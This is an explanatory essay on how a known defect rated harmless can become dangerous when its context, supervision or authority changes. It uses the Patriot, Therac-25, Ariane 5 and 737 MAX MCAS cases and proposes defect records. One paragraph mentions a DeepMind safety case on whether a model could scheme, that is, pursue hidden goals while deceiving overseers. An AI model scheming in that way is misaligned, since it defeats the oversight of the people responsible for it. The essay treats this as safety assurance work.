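# When a defect judged harmless in one deployment context becomes dangerous in another

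## What a severity rating says and what it takes for granted

A defect is a known fault or limitation of a component. It may be a coding error, or something that a trained AI model does badly, such as misreading numbers in a table. Engineers who find a defect usually give it a severity rating, such as low, major or critical, which helps them decide whether to fix it before release or accept it. The rating depends on both the defect and the deployment context, which includes the environment, the users, the component's permissions, the systems connected to it and whoever supervises it. If somebody moves the component to another context, the rating can become wrong even though the defect hasn't changed. Re-rating means working out the severity again for the new context.

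Few people dispute that the same action can be a nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of someone who needs assistance. It is harder to say which facts change the severity, and by how much.

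### Why products ship with known defects

Fixing a defect takes time, a fix can introduce new errors, and many defects affect few people. So makers release products with defects they know about, sometimes openly. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie*, part of the release notes for version 13 of a Linux-based operating system, lists more than thirty severe bugs still open at release. One affects only a particular model of Dell laptop, which it can stop from starting after an upgrade. Another, in the office suite LibreOffice, can delete a file that two programs on the same machine have open at once, a situation many people will never encounter.

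Medical devices also reach patients with known defects. The FDA, which regulates these devices in the United States, uses the term "unresolved software anomaly" for a defect that the maker has chosen, based on risk, not to fix. Its 2023 guidance recommends that makers list every such anomaly, with how they found it, its root cause where possible, its effect on safety and effectiveness, and their reason for leaving it in. Makers may sort defects by type with any scheme they like, but the FDA wants them to judge each defect's effect separately, based on the software's intended use.

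### From a defect to an expected harm

Safety engineers distinguish a defect from the harm it can cause. *System Safety* (US Department of Defense, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. Severity is the size of the accident's possible consequences, and risk combines severity with the accident's probability. On these definitions, a defect's severity depends entirely on the accidents it can contribute to in a particular system. The definition of a safety case also includes the context. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

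A simple model shows where the context enters:

expected harm per use = trigger rate × uncaught share × harm when uncaught

The trigger rate is how often the context produces the conditions that trigger the defect. The uncaught share is the fraction of those occasions on which no person or mechanism stops the error in time. The last term is the average damage from an uncaught error.

Suppose a language model misstates a figure in 1 of every 200 outputs. A company first uses it to summarise reports for staff, who catch 90% of the wrong figures. Each one they miss costs $20 in wasted work, so the expected harm is 1/200 × 0.1 × $20, or $0.01 per output, and an engineer could reasonably grade the defect as minor. The company then lets the same model read invoices and pay them automatically. Nobody checks the payments, and each wrong one costs $5,000. The expected harm is now 1/200 × 1 × $5,000,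 or $25 per output, which is 2,500 times as much even though the model's error rate is the same.

Losing the readers multiplies the expected harm per output by 10, and the greater harm from a miss multiplies it by 250. The table gives the expected harm per output for each combination.

| | Readers catch 90% | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs $20 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| A miss costs $5,000 | $2.50 | $25 |

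If someone were hired to check the payments and caught errors at the same rate as the readers of the summaries, the defect would therefore be 250 times worse than its original grade implied. To bring the cost back down to one cent, the checker could miss only 1 in 2,500 wrong payments.

These figures are per use, so the total harm also depends on the number of uses. At 10,000 outputs a month, the invented defect costs $100 in summaries and $250,000 in payments. The workshop participants made a similar point about driving: one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles with the same faulty decision-making. An average also doesn't show whether the harm comes as many small losses or a single very large one.

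A more basic objection is that engineers seldom know the three numbers. In conventional software, the trigger rate is the hardest to estimate. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and rejects historical data as a basis for it. The FDA warns that unrealistically low estimates lead to inappropriate safety measures, and suggests that makers who cannot estimate the probability set it to 1. With a trained model, testers can at least count errors in a sample, though the result holds only for similar inputs. Re-rating a defect is somewhat easier than rating it from scratch, because it mostly requires the ratio between two contexts, and any term that stays the same cancels out. In the payment example, engineers can calculate that the expected harm has grown 2,500-fold without knowing that the model errs once in 200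 outputs, but they need good reason to think the error rate has not changed.

### One grade for three quantities

Bug trackers, the databases in which engineers log defects, usually record much less than this. Bugzilla's *Understanding a Bug*, the manual for one such tracker, describes a severity field with a single value, ranging from "blocker" for an unusable application to "trivial" for a minor cosmetic issue. Other fields record the affected version and the computing environment where somebody found the bug, but not the set of conditions that made it tolerable.

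Mozilla's *Defect Severity*, the guide for grading Firefox bugs, shows how many considerations go into a single grade. A crash that loses data gets the top grade because of the harm it does. A bug that hid an important message from users of the dark theme missed the top grade partly because it appeared on only one operating system, which is a matter of trigger rate, and partly because it left the browser working. Another bug, which stopped videos from playing on several sites, missed it because users could avoid the problem by switching off a privacy feature. These grades are reasonable for Firefox, since Mozilla defines severity as the effect on Firefox. But if another company built the browser into a kiosk that ran on the affected operating system and locked the settings, it would inherit both lower grades even though every kiosk would run the affected system and no user could switch off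 the privacy feature. Numerical security scores can likewise be reused where the reasons behind them no longer apply.

Longer documents can also leave their assumptions about deployment unclear. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that one of its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind stated that the case applied to internal deployment, but did not fully explain which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Anyone checking whether the argument still held after a change would first have to guess which system and uses it originally covered.

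### Four changes that can void a rating

A new environment mainly changes how often a defect is triggered. A clear case is the failure of an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) examined for the US Congress. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and lost a little precision whenever it converted that count for use in tracking. The resulting error grew with the hours since the last restart, and it shifted the area of sky the radar searched for its target. The shift was about 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after 8 hours, and 137 metres after 20 hours, by which point the target was outside the search area.

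Designers meant the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf War the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and the shift had reached 687 metres, when it failed to engage an incoming Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The shift also grows with the target's velocity, and a Scud flies at about Mach 5, while the original design was for targets of up to about Mach 2. The Patriot's arithmetic had stayed the same, as had the guidance code that the Ariane 5 rocket inherited from its slower predecessor. Trained models are exposed to this kind of change too. Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria.

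With less supervision, whether by people or by hardware, a larger share of failures goes uncaught. *The Therac-25 Incidents* describes a software error implicated in the deaths of patients who received radiation treatment in Tyler, Texas. An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but it also had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that limited the consequences. The Therac-25's manufacturer relied on software to control and monitor the hardware and, as Leveson recounts in *Safeware*, decided not to duplicate all of the existing safety mechanisms.

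The presence of human reviewers is poor evidence of how many errors they catch. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English test for immigrants to Britain. Two staff members had to agree before the company treated a flagged result as invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised alarm, yet the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. An engineer who had assumed that two reviewers would catch nearly every error would have been badly wrong. Supervision can also be lost when a system is sold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment" behind the developer's safety claim. It recommends that developers state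 their assumptions of use, which are the conditions that must hold in the customer's system for the claim to remain true.

Giving a component more authority, meaning more power to change the world through its own output, mainly raises the harm when an error gets through. A model that only answers questions has little authority, while an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, can have a great deal. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. A company that connects a chat model to its bank account changes only those surroundings, so a test of the model alone would show no difference.

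The Department of Defense has built this into its rules, which grade software by its control over hardware as well as by the severity of a possible accident. For an accident that could cause a permanent partial disability, the rules require safety-specific testing if the software only supplies information that an operator may use. If the software acts on its own with no chance for anyone to intervene, they require analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth testing. This scale mixes authority with supervision, since its top level covers software that nobody can stop in time. The two often change together, as in the payment example, but separating them is useful because a spending limit reduces the harm of an error, while a reviewer reduces the number of errors that get through.

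New connections to other components can change any of the three terms. A new data source may supply the unusual inputs that trigger the defect. A program that acts on the output immediately may leave no time for anyone to catch a mistake, and one that copies the output into many other systems multiplies the damage. For this reason, the Department of Defense wants engineers to re-evaluate the control category of older software when it joins a larger system of systems. This happens repeatedly with AI because, as *AI Safety* notes, an agent and its monitors can together become one component of a larger system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can assess an AI system's safety properties apart from the surrounding system, because the model's behaviour depends so closely on the context that other software assembles for it.

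### Unknown faults and ratings that were never right

Some faults that do damage in a new setting were never rated, because nobody had found them. The remedy in those cases is better testing. The Therac error seems to be such a case. According to Leveson, the bug was discovered in the Therac-20 only after an accident with the Therac-25, and the manufacturer's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared some routines. The Therac-20's interlocks had presumably kept the fault from attracting attention. Nobody had judged it harmless, but if someone had, the loss of that protection in the Therac-25 would have voided the rating.

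In other cases engineers knew of the defect but misjudged it from the start. Suppose the readers in the invented example had caught only 10% of the wrong figures. The expected harm of a summary would then have been $0.09, nine times the estimate, even before anyone automated payments. A reviewer can distinguish this error from a voided rating by putting the true values for the original context into the formula. If the grade fails with those values, the first judgement was wrong, whereas if it fails only with the values for the new context, the change of context voided the rating.

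Real cases are often harder to classify than this. Hoffmann distinguishes AI failures, where a system makes errors, from harm that a working system causes in a context it doesn't suit, and warns that several mechanisms can operate at once. The defect itself may also change, since a supplier can update an AI model without the consent of those who build on it.

In the Patriot case, the context had changed, and officials also misjudged the defect about two weeks before the attack. The batteries had been in their new role for months when, on 11 February 1991, the Army's project office received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area shifted by 20% after 8 hours of running. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, but GAO reports that they considered the Israeli experience atypical and presumed that nobody ran the system long enough for it to fail. They did not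 use the data to work out how long that was, although a simple extrapolation gives about 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. A crew that had been given the 20-hour figure could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

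## Recording why a defect was judged harmless

Like the Patriot crew at Dhahran, the European engineers who reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket on Ariane 5 had no stated limit for a known defect. Engineers had examined the defect and decided to leave it in, but they hadn't recorded why in a place where people working on the new rocket would see it.

### The failure of Ariane 5 Flight 501

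Ariane 5 took off for the first time on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed experts to explain the loss, and their findings are in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the loss cost about $370 million and delayed the programme by a year.

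The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its orientation and movement. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, particularly in their software.

One routine in that software calculated the "horizontal bias", a figure related to the rocket's horizontal velocity that indicated how precisely the unit had aligned itself. The software then converted the figure from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the figure exceeded that limit. The standby unit's computer registered an error and shut down, and the active unit's computer did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

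The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer processed this as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

### Why engineers left the variable unprotected

Engineers had checked every operation in the unit's software that could raise an error, and found seven variables that might overflow in a conversion like this. Protecting a conversion takes processing time, and the project aimed to keep the load on the unit's computer at or below 80%. The engineers protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. According to the Inquiry Board, partners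 at several contractual levels made this decision jointly.

The decision did no harm on Ariane 4, whose trajectory keeps the horizontal bias below the limit, with an adequate margin, for the first 40 seconds of flight. The unit never failed in this way on that rocket. Ariane 5 accelerates faster at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as quickly, so the trigger rate went from practically zero to near certainty for any flight on the new trajectory. The defect's severity had been low only because of the old trajectory. The other two terms of the formula were presumably as bad on Ariane 4 as on Ariane 5, since an overflow on Ariane 4 would also have shut the unit down in mid-flight.

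The calculation that failed had no purpose in flight. It was part of the alignment routine, which gives meaningful results only before lift-off, while the rocket stands still in a known position. On earlier Ariane models, engineers let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If someone stopped the countdown in the last few seconds, the ground equipment then had time to take back control, and the launch team avoided a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that they were reluctant to change software that worked. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before the ignition command, so the routine would have stopped by itself about 10 seconds after the failure that destroyed the rocket.

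The standby unit was no help because it ran identical software and measured the same motion. Ariane's engineers had designed the error handling for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the broken unit and switch to the other. The specification required the processor to stop after any error of this kind. But the overflow came from a design error that both units shared, so both shut down although their hardware still worked. The board considered the shutdown the step that finally proved fatal, and suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. An engineer who counted the standby unit as a safeguard would have estimated the uncaught share at close to zero, but for this defect it was 1.

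### What the record lacked

The Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. The partners had agreed on the assumption behind the decision, but the volume of project documents hid it from outside reviewers, although nobody had meant to conceal it. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, and the specification did not state the operating limits that resulted from how engineers had implemented the software. The board wanted a statement of such limits, or "declaration of limitation", to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

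The unit went through rigorous environmental tests, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification did not include them. A ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the failure. Engineers at another site simulated the complete flight many times, but they used software stand-ins for the two units. They had planned to include the real electronics but dropped the idea in 1992. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the rocket's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

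The engineers' low rating was correct for Ariane 4, but they apparently reached it without calculating how far the values were from the limit. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could reach after lift-off. Anyone who had looked for the calculation before reusing the unit would have noticed that it was missing.

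Several of the 14 recommendations in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* deal with this problem. The board wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values equipment supplies, and to check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data, and reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had done a check.

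### The dispute over the lesson

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the failure a "reuse specification error". They recommended contracts, which are conditions written into the code that other software must satisfy before it uses a routine. Here, the condition would have been that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has such conditions built in. They thought a contract would probably have prevented the crash, chiefly because reviewers would have checked every use of the routine against its condition. Tests with the conditions switched on might also have caught the problem.

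They conceded that the checks would probably have been turned off during the flight to save processing time. Leaving them on might not have helped, because a broken condition raises an error and the unit's specification required the processor to stop after any such error. The rocket would presumably have crashed in the same way.

Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for fighter aircraft, thought the review would probably have failed as well. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) listed what would have had to go right. A programmer would have had to write down a condition that the team thought almost impossible to break, and to write it correctly. A reviewer with the right expertise would have had to read the code, give this condition enough attention among many others, and have the flight data to test it. If, for illustration, each of these five steps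 independently had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about one in three.

Jézéquel and Meyer's own example shows how easily the second step can go wrong. Their condition applied to an integer, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the error would have occurred before the check. The condition also had no lower limit, though a large enough negative number would overflow too.

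The inquiry's findings support Garlington's point about the flight data. The partners had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so a reviewer at the supplier would have had a limit and nothing to compare it with. The same objection applies to the board's confidence in a declaration of limitation, which could have worked only if somebody who had the trajectory compared it with the declared limit. The board's recommendation to put trajectory data into specifications would supply what the reviewer lacked.

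Jézéquel later conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. On this account, it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open where the condition should be written. In a Usenet exchange between Meyer and Gillon (2000), David Gillon objected that the Ariane team had reused the whole inertial unit as a piece of equipment, not a software routine. Engineers who install a finished unit have little reason to read its code, so the unit's specification should state the limit, even if it also appears elsewhere. Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes, accepted the board's demand for a list of restrictions that follow from a design, but warned that any such list is almost certain to be incomplete.

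Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, blamed the failure on system engineering, the work of turning the needs of the whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts. He thought everyone else was wrong to blame software engineering. The possible values of the horizontal bias depend on the physics of the flight, which software engineers do not control and cannot guess. They had correctly implemented an incomplete specification, and the same conversion would have failed the same way in hardware.

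The specification omitted the trajectory, which supports much of Le Lann's argument. But the software engineers knew more than Le Lann implies. They had identified the horizontal bias as one of seven variables at risk, and the question had gone up through several contractual levels, where somebody could presumably have supplied a trajectory. Le Lann also accused the board of overlooking the weakness of two identical units, but the board had warned that losing a software function is hazardous because both units run the same software.

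My reading of the evidence is that a contract in the code would have been a modest help.

The limit had to be written down, and someone who had the new trajectory had to compare it with the limit. The partners' agreement to leave the trajectory out made that comparison unlikely.

### Assumptions of use in cars

Car makers face this problem all the time, because suppliers develop components before they know which vehicles will use them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, as the baseline standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. The standard lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without a complete definition of the surrounding system. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context*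 (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions about the missing safety goals, architecture and operating conditions, and derives the component's safety requirements from those assumptions.

These are assumptions of use, and they have to reach whoever builds the component into a vehicle. They are usually recorded in a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as a description of the constraints and required activities for integrating or using the component. According to the engineering firm Embitel, if an assumption does not match the vehicle, engineers analyse the impact and then accept the difference, change the vehicle's design or change the component.

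ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, but a trained model can be dangerous while working as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's limitations when nothing has malfunctioned. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how ISO 21448 applies to a component that plans a vehicle's path. The supplier documents the component's limitations, the conditions that trigger them, and the assumptions of use, and can derive a target for how often each limitation may appear. The car maker then checks whether those assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

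Under this arrangement, the party that knows the new context makes the comparison, which did not happen in the Ariane case. The arrangement would still have missed the horizontal bias if the supplier had listed only its initial assumptions. The 16-bit limit became a restriction when engineers later chose which conversions to protect, so a supplier has to add to the list whenever engineers decide to leave a defect in.

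### Lists of unresolved anomalies in medical devices

Makers of medical software do keep a list of such decisions. The FDA treats this list of unresolved anomalies as separate from the documentation of development and maintenance processes, which makers can provide by declaring conformity with IEC 62304, the life-cycle standard for medical device software. The evaluation of each anomaly should cover how operators use the device, which affects whether anyone would catch the error. Where appropriate, makers should also tell users about workarounds. The FDA expects the software requirements to include the ranges and limits of the values that the software will accept, which is close to the declaration that Ariane's specification lacked.

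Innolitics' *Unresolved Anomalies* requires a reason for not correcting each anomaly but only suggests ranking anomalies by risk level. This is sensible because a later engineer can use the reason to work out a new risk level, but can't recover the reason from the risk level. A defect may need a second reason that covers security, because an input that patients and doctors almost never produce by accident may be easy for an attacker to produce on purpose. The trade guide MedDeviceGuide reports that the FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance also requires a security assessment of unresolved anomalies.

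The FDA's list does not include the conditions under which a manufacturer's reason for judging a defect harmless would stop being valid. This omission matters less while the software stays in one device with one intended use. If another company reused a module from that device, its engineers would have to work out those conditions from the manufacturer's explanation.

### Assumption records for trained models

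The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues asks developers to record those conditions. In one of its examples, developers assume that an object classification model will run only in good light. They may base this assumption on the sensors' capabilities, earlier uses, or the images used to train and test the model. Hawkins and colleagues consider it crucial to record this as a key assumption, because the model may no longer meet its safety requirements in low light. They also want the finished system to check such assumptions during operation.

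AMLAS spreads the relevant information over several documents. Descriptions of the system and its environment record facts such as how closely an independent clinician examines a cancer-screening model's output. An "erroneous behaviour log" lists the wrong outputs developers expect, so that engineers can design the rest of the system to cope with them. For example, a pedestrian detector may briefly fail to detect somebody who walks behind an object. Since people do not suddenly disappear, the car's other software can ignore a gap of a few frames. The missed detection is tolerable only because of that software, and a company that reused the detector without it would need to know this.

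"Good light" is a much vaguer limit than 32,767. A useful record would give the measured light levels of the test images and the error rate at each level, so an engineer planning to use the model at dusk could see whether anyone had tested it in similar light. AMLAS focuses on models trained on fixed, labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

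Companies that build on somebody else's AI model may receive no record of why a defect was judged harmless. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends that these companies quantify and justify their own security assumptions about the model, even if they cannot see inside it. These assumptions are better than nothing, but a supplier who knows of a defect can describe it far more precisely than a customer who has to guess.

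### A record for one defect

The following record combines these practices. It describes the horizontal bias as engineers could have recorded it for Ariane 4 before anyone reused the unit. The entries are based on the inquiry's findings, except for the owner, which is a proposal.

| Field | What to write | Entry for the horizontal bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions that make the defect show itself, in numbers where possible | A value outside −32,768 to 32,767, after any scaling, while the alignment routine runs (until about 40 seconds after lift-off) |
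| Observed rate | Failures, number of trials, and the context of those trials | No failures on Ariane 4 flights with this type of unit; add the number of flights |
| Who catches it | The person or mechanism, and the share of errors caught | Nobody; a standby unit with the same software fails too |
| Authority | What the component's output can change | The main computer steers the rocket with the unit's data |
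| Worst harm | The worst credible result of an uncaught error | Loss of the rocket and its payload |
| Assumptions of use | What must remain true for the rating to hold | The trajectory keeps the value within range, with a stated margin, for as long as the alignment routine runs |
| Evidence | The calculation, test or data behind each assumption | Reasoning that the value has a physical limit or a large margin; no calculation from trajectory data |
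| Owner | Who must check the record again, and when | The lead contractor, before any change of rocket, trajectory or alignment period |

Naming an owner matters because several partners shared the original decision, and the board asked for clear-cut authority among them. The lead contractor is a reasonable choice because it simulated the whole flight and so had the trajectory.

Keeping records takes time, and Garlington warned that writing and analysing conditions leaves less time for other safety work. Nobody could fill in eight fields for each of the thousands of problems that, by the board's account, reviewers handled in the Ariane 5 programme. But engineers need this much detail only for defects that they knowingly leave in and that could do serious harm, which in the inertial unit's conversions meant three variables.

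An engineer preparing the unit for Ariane 5 could have seen from this record that only the trajectory had kept the defect from destroying the rocket. The engineer would then have asked for the highest horizontal bias on an Ariane 4 flight. If the bias grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fivefold increase in velocity would have been safe only if that peak was below about 6,550, a fifth of the limit. The evidence field doesn't include the peak, so the engineer would have had to calculate it before approving the reuse.

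## Recognising the changes that void a rating

A record like the one for the horizontal bias is useful only if its owner notices a relevant change. On Ariane the change was hard to miss, because the unit was going into a new rocket. Changes during development attract less attention. A year before regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers added some low-speed values to a table in its flight software, and several of the aircraft's safety documents still described the earlier version.

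### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX is an update of the 737 Next Generation (NG) with larger engines. At a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the new engines and their housings tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

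The first version of MCAS for the MAX could activate only at high speed, in conditions airline flights do not normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers let MCAS activate at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

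MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the high reading persisted. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two crashes that followed such readings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered every push except the last few. All 189 people on board died. A similar sensor error preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

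The sensors were the same as on the NG, where a false reading could confuse the crew but there was no MCAS to turn it into repeated nose-down commands. Boeing gave this old defect far more control over the aircraft by connecting the sensors to the stabiliser.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Its pilots could also override it by pulling back on the control column.

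### The "major" rating and the pilots it depended on

Boeing graded failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It rated unintended MCAS activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in ordinary flying. That grade meant the failure was unlikely and might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that the grade was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. Rating a failure too low could therefore leave the aircraft without a safeguard that would have made the mistake less dangerous.

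The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how Boeing used these figures as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

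The higher limit made slow reactions more dangerous. At that rate, MCAS needs about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. A pilot who took that long to react would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had assumed, whereas the old limit would have stopped a single activation at 0.6 degrees however slow the pilot was. The angles are not directly comparable, since an aircraft often needs larger control movements at low speed. But the new version relied more on pilots reacting quickly, and Boeing had least evidence about how quickly they would react.

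The reviewers could find no studies that supported the four-second response time. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while airline pilots on a routine flight expect none. FAA and NASA studies had found that pilots sometimes take much longer to respond, and that private pilots in some cases take many minutes.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses.

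A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. They eventually switched off the electric trim, which drives the stabiliser, and landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail to catch the fault, but none of the three crews, including the one that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed.

The rating was already doubtful before the limit went up. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers noted that a typical reaction took about four seconds, which gave them some reason to treat this one as unusually slow. They still recorded the result repeatedly from 2015 onwards, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never gave it to the FAA. The original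 rating thus depended on an assumption that Boeing's own test had contradicted, and the 2016 change made the rating depend on it more heavily.

### Two readings of the 2016 change

After the crashes, reporters asked why the larger limit had not led to a new safety assessment. In AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, an FAA spokesman answers that the change "did not affect the most critical phase of flight". The FAA considered that phase to be cruising at higher speeds, and the spokesman added that lower speeds often require greater control movements. Boeing had reasoned the same way.

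The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed, updated or validated its assumptions as the design changed, and that several documents were out of date.

| Document | What was out of date | Boeing's reason, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | No description of how MCAS had expanded to low speeds | None given |
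| System safety assessment | Covered the software requirements only up to Revision C; low-speed values arrived in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E | High speed was the critical case |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | No update after Boeing introduced MCAS | The worst sensor failure was already catastrophic |

The NTSB reports that pilots did evaluate the hazard again in a motion simulator after March 2016, and that Boeing kept the rating. The international reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, so the evaluation may never have become part of a formal analysis. The evaluation was also unlikely to expose the problem, because Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alerts, and a team that repeats an assessment with the same assumptions can get the same wrong answer.

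The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which safety standards applied to the MAX. The reviewers also had no concerns about how MCAS normally worked at high speed. The FAA's position was therefore defensible as an account of procedure, but it was a weak safety argument because it left open whether low-speed flight had become dangerous in a new way.

### Why checking the known worst case is not enough

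Engineers cannot repeat every analysis after every change, so they need a way to decide which changes matter. It seems sensible to ask whether a change affects the worst case they know of, because if that case is still acceptable, milder ones should be too.

This reasoning fails because the ranking of scenarios was made for the old design. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an MCAS failure does 8 units of harm at high speed and 2 at low speed. A change then raises the low-speed figure to 10. An engineer who checks only the high-speed case will correctly find that it is still 8 but miss the new worst case. To use the filter safely, the engineer would need to know that the change had not raised any other scenario above 8, which requires checking the scenarios the filter was supposed to skip.

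Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a different weakness. It considered one combination, in which one sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. This was already rated catastrophic, so MCAS could not worsen the rating, and Boeing left the analysis unchanged. But after MCAS was added, a false reading from one sensor could be enough to start a disaster. If each sensor failed independently on 1 flight in 100,000 (an invented figure), both would fail on 1 flight in 10 billion. The worst outcome would be the same as before, but a single failure that could lead to it would be about 100,000 times as likely as the double failure Boeing had analysed.

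Boeing also concluded that several unintended activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain only partly countered the first activation. He countered the second in full, but the aircraft was still out of balance.

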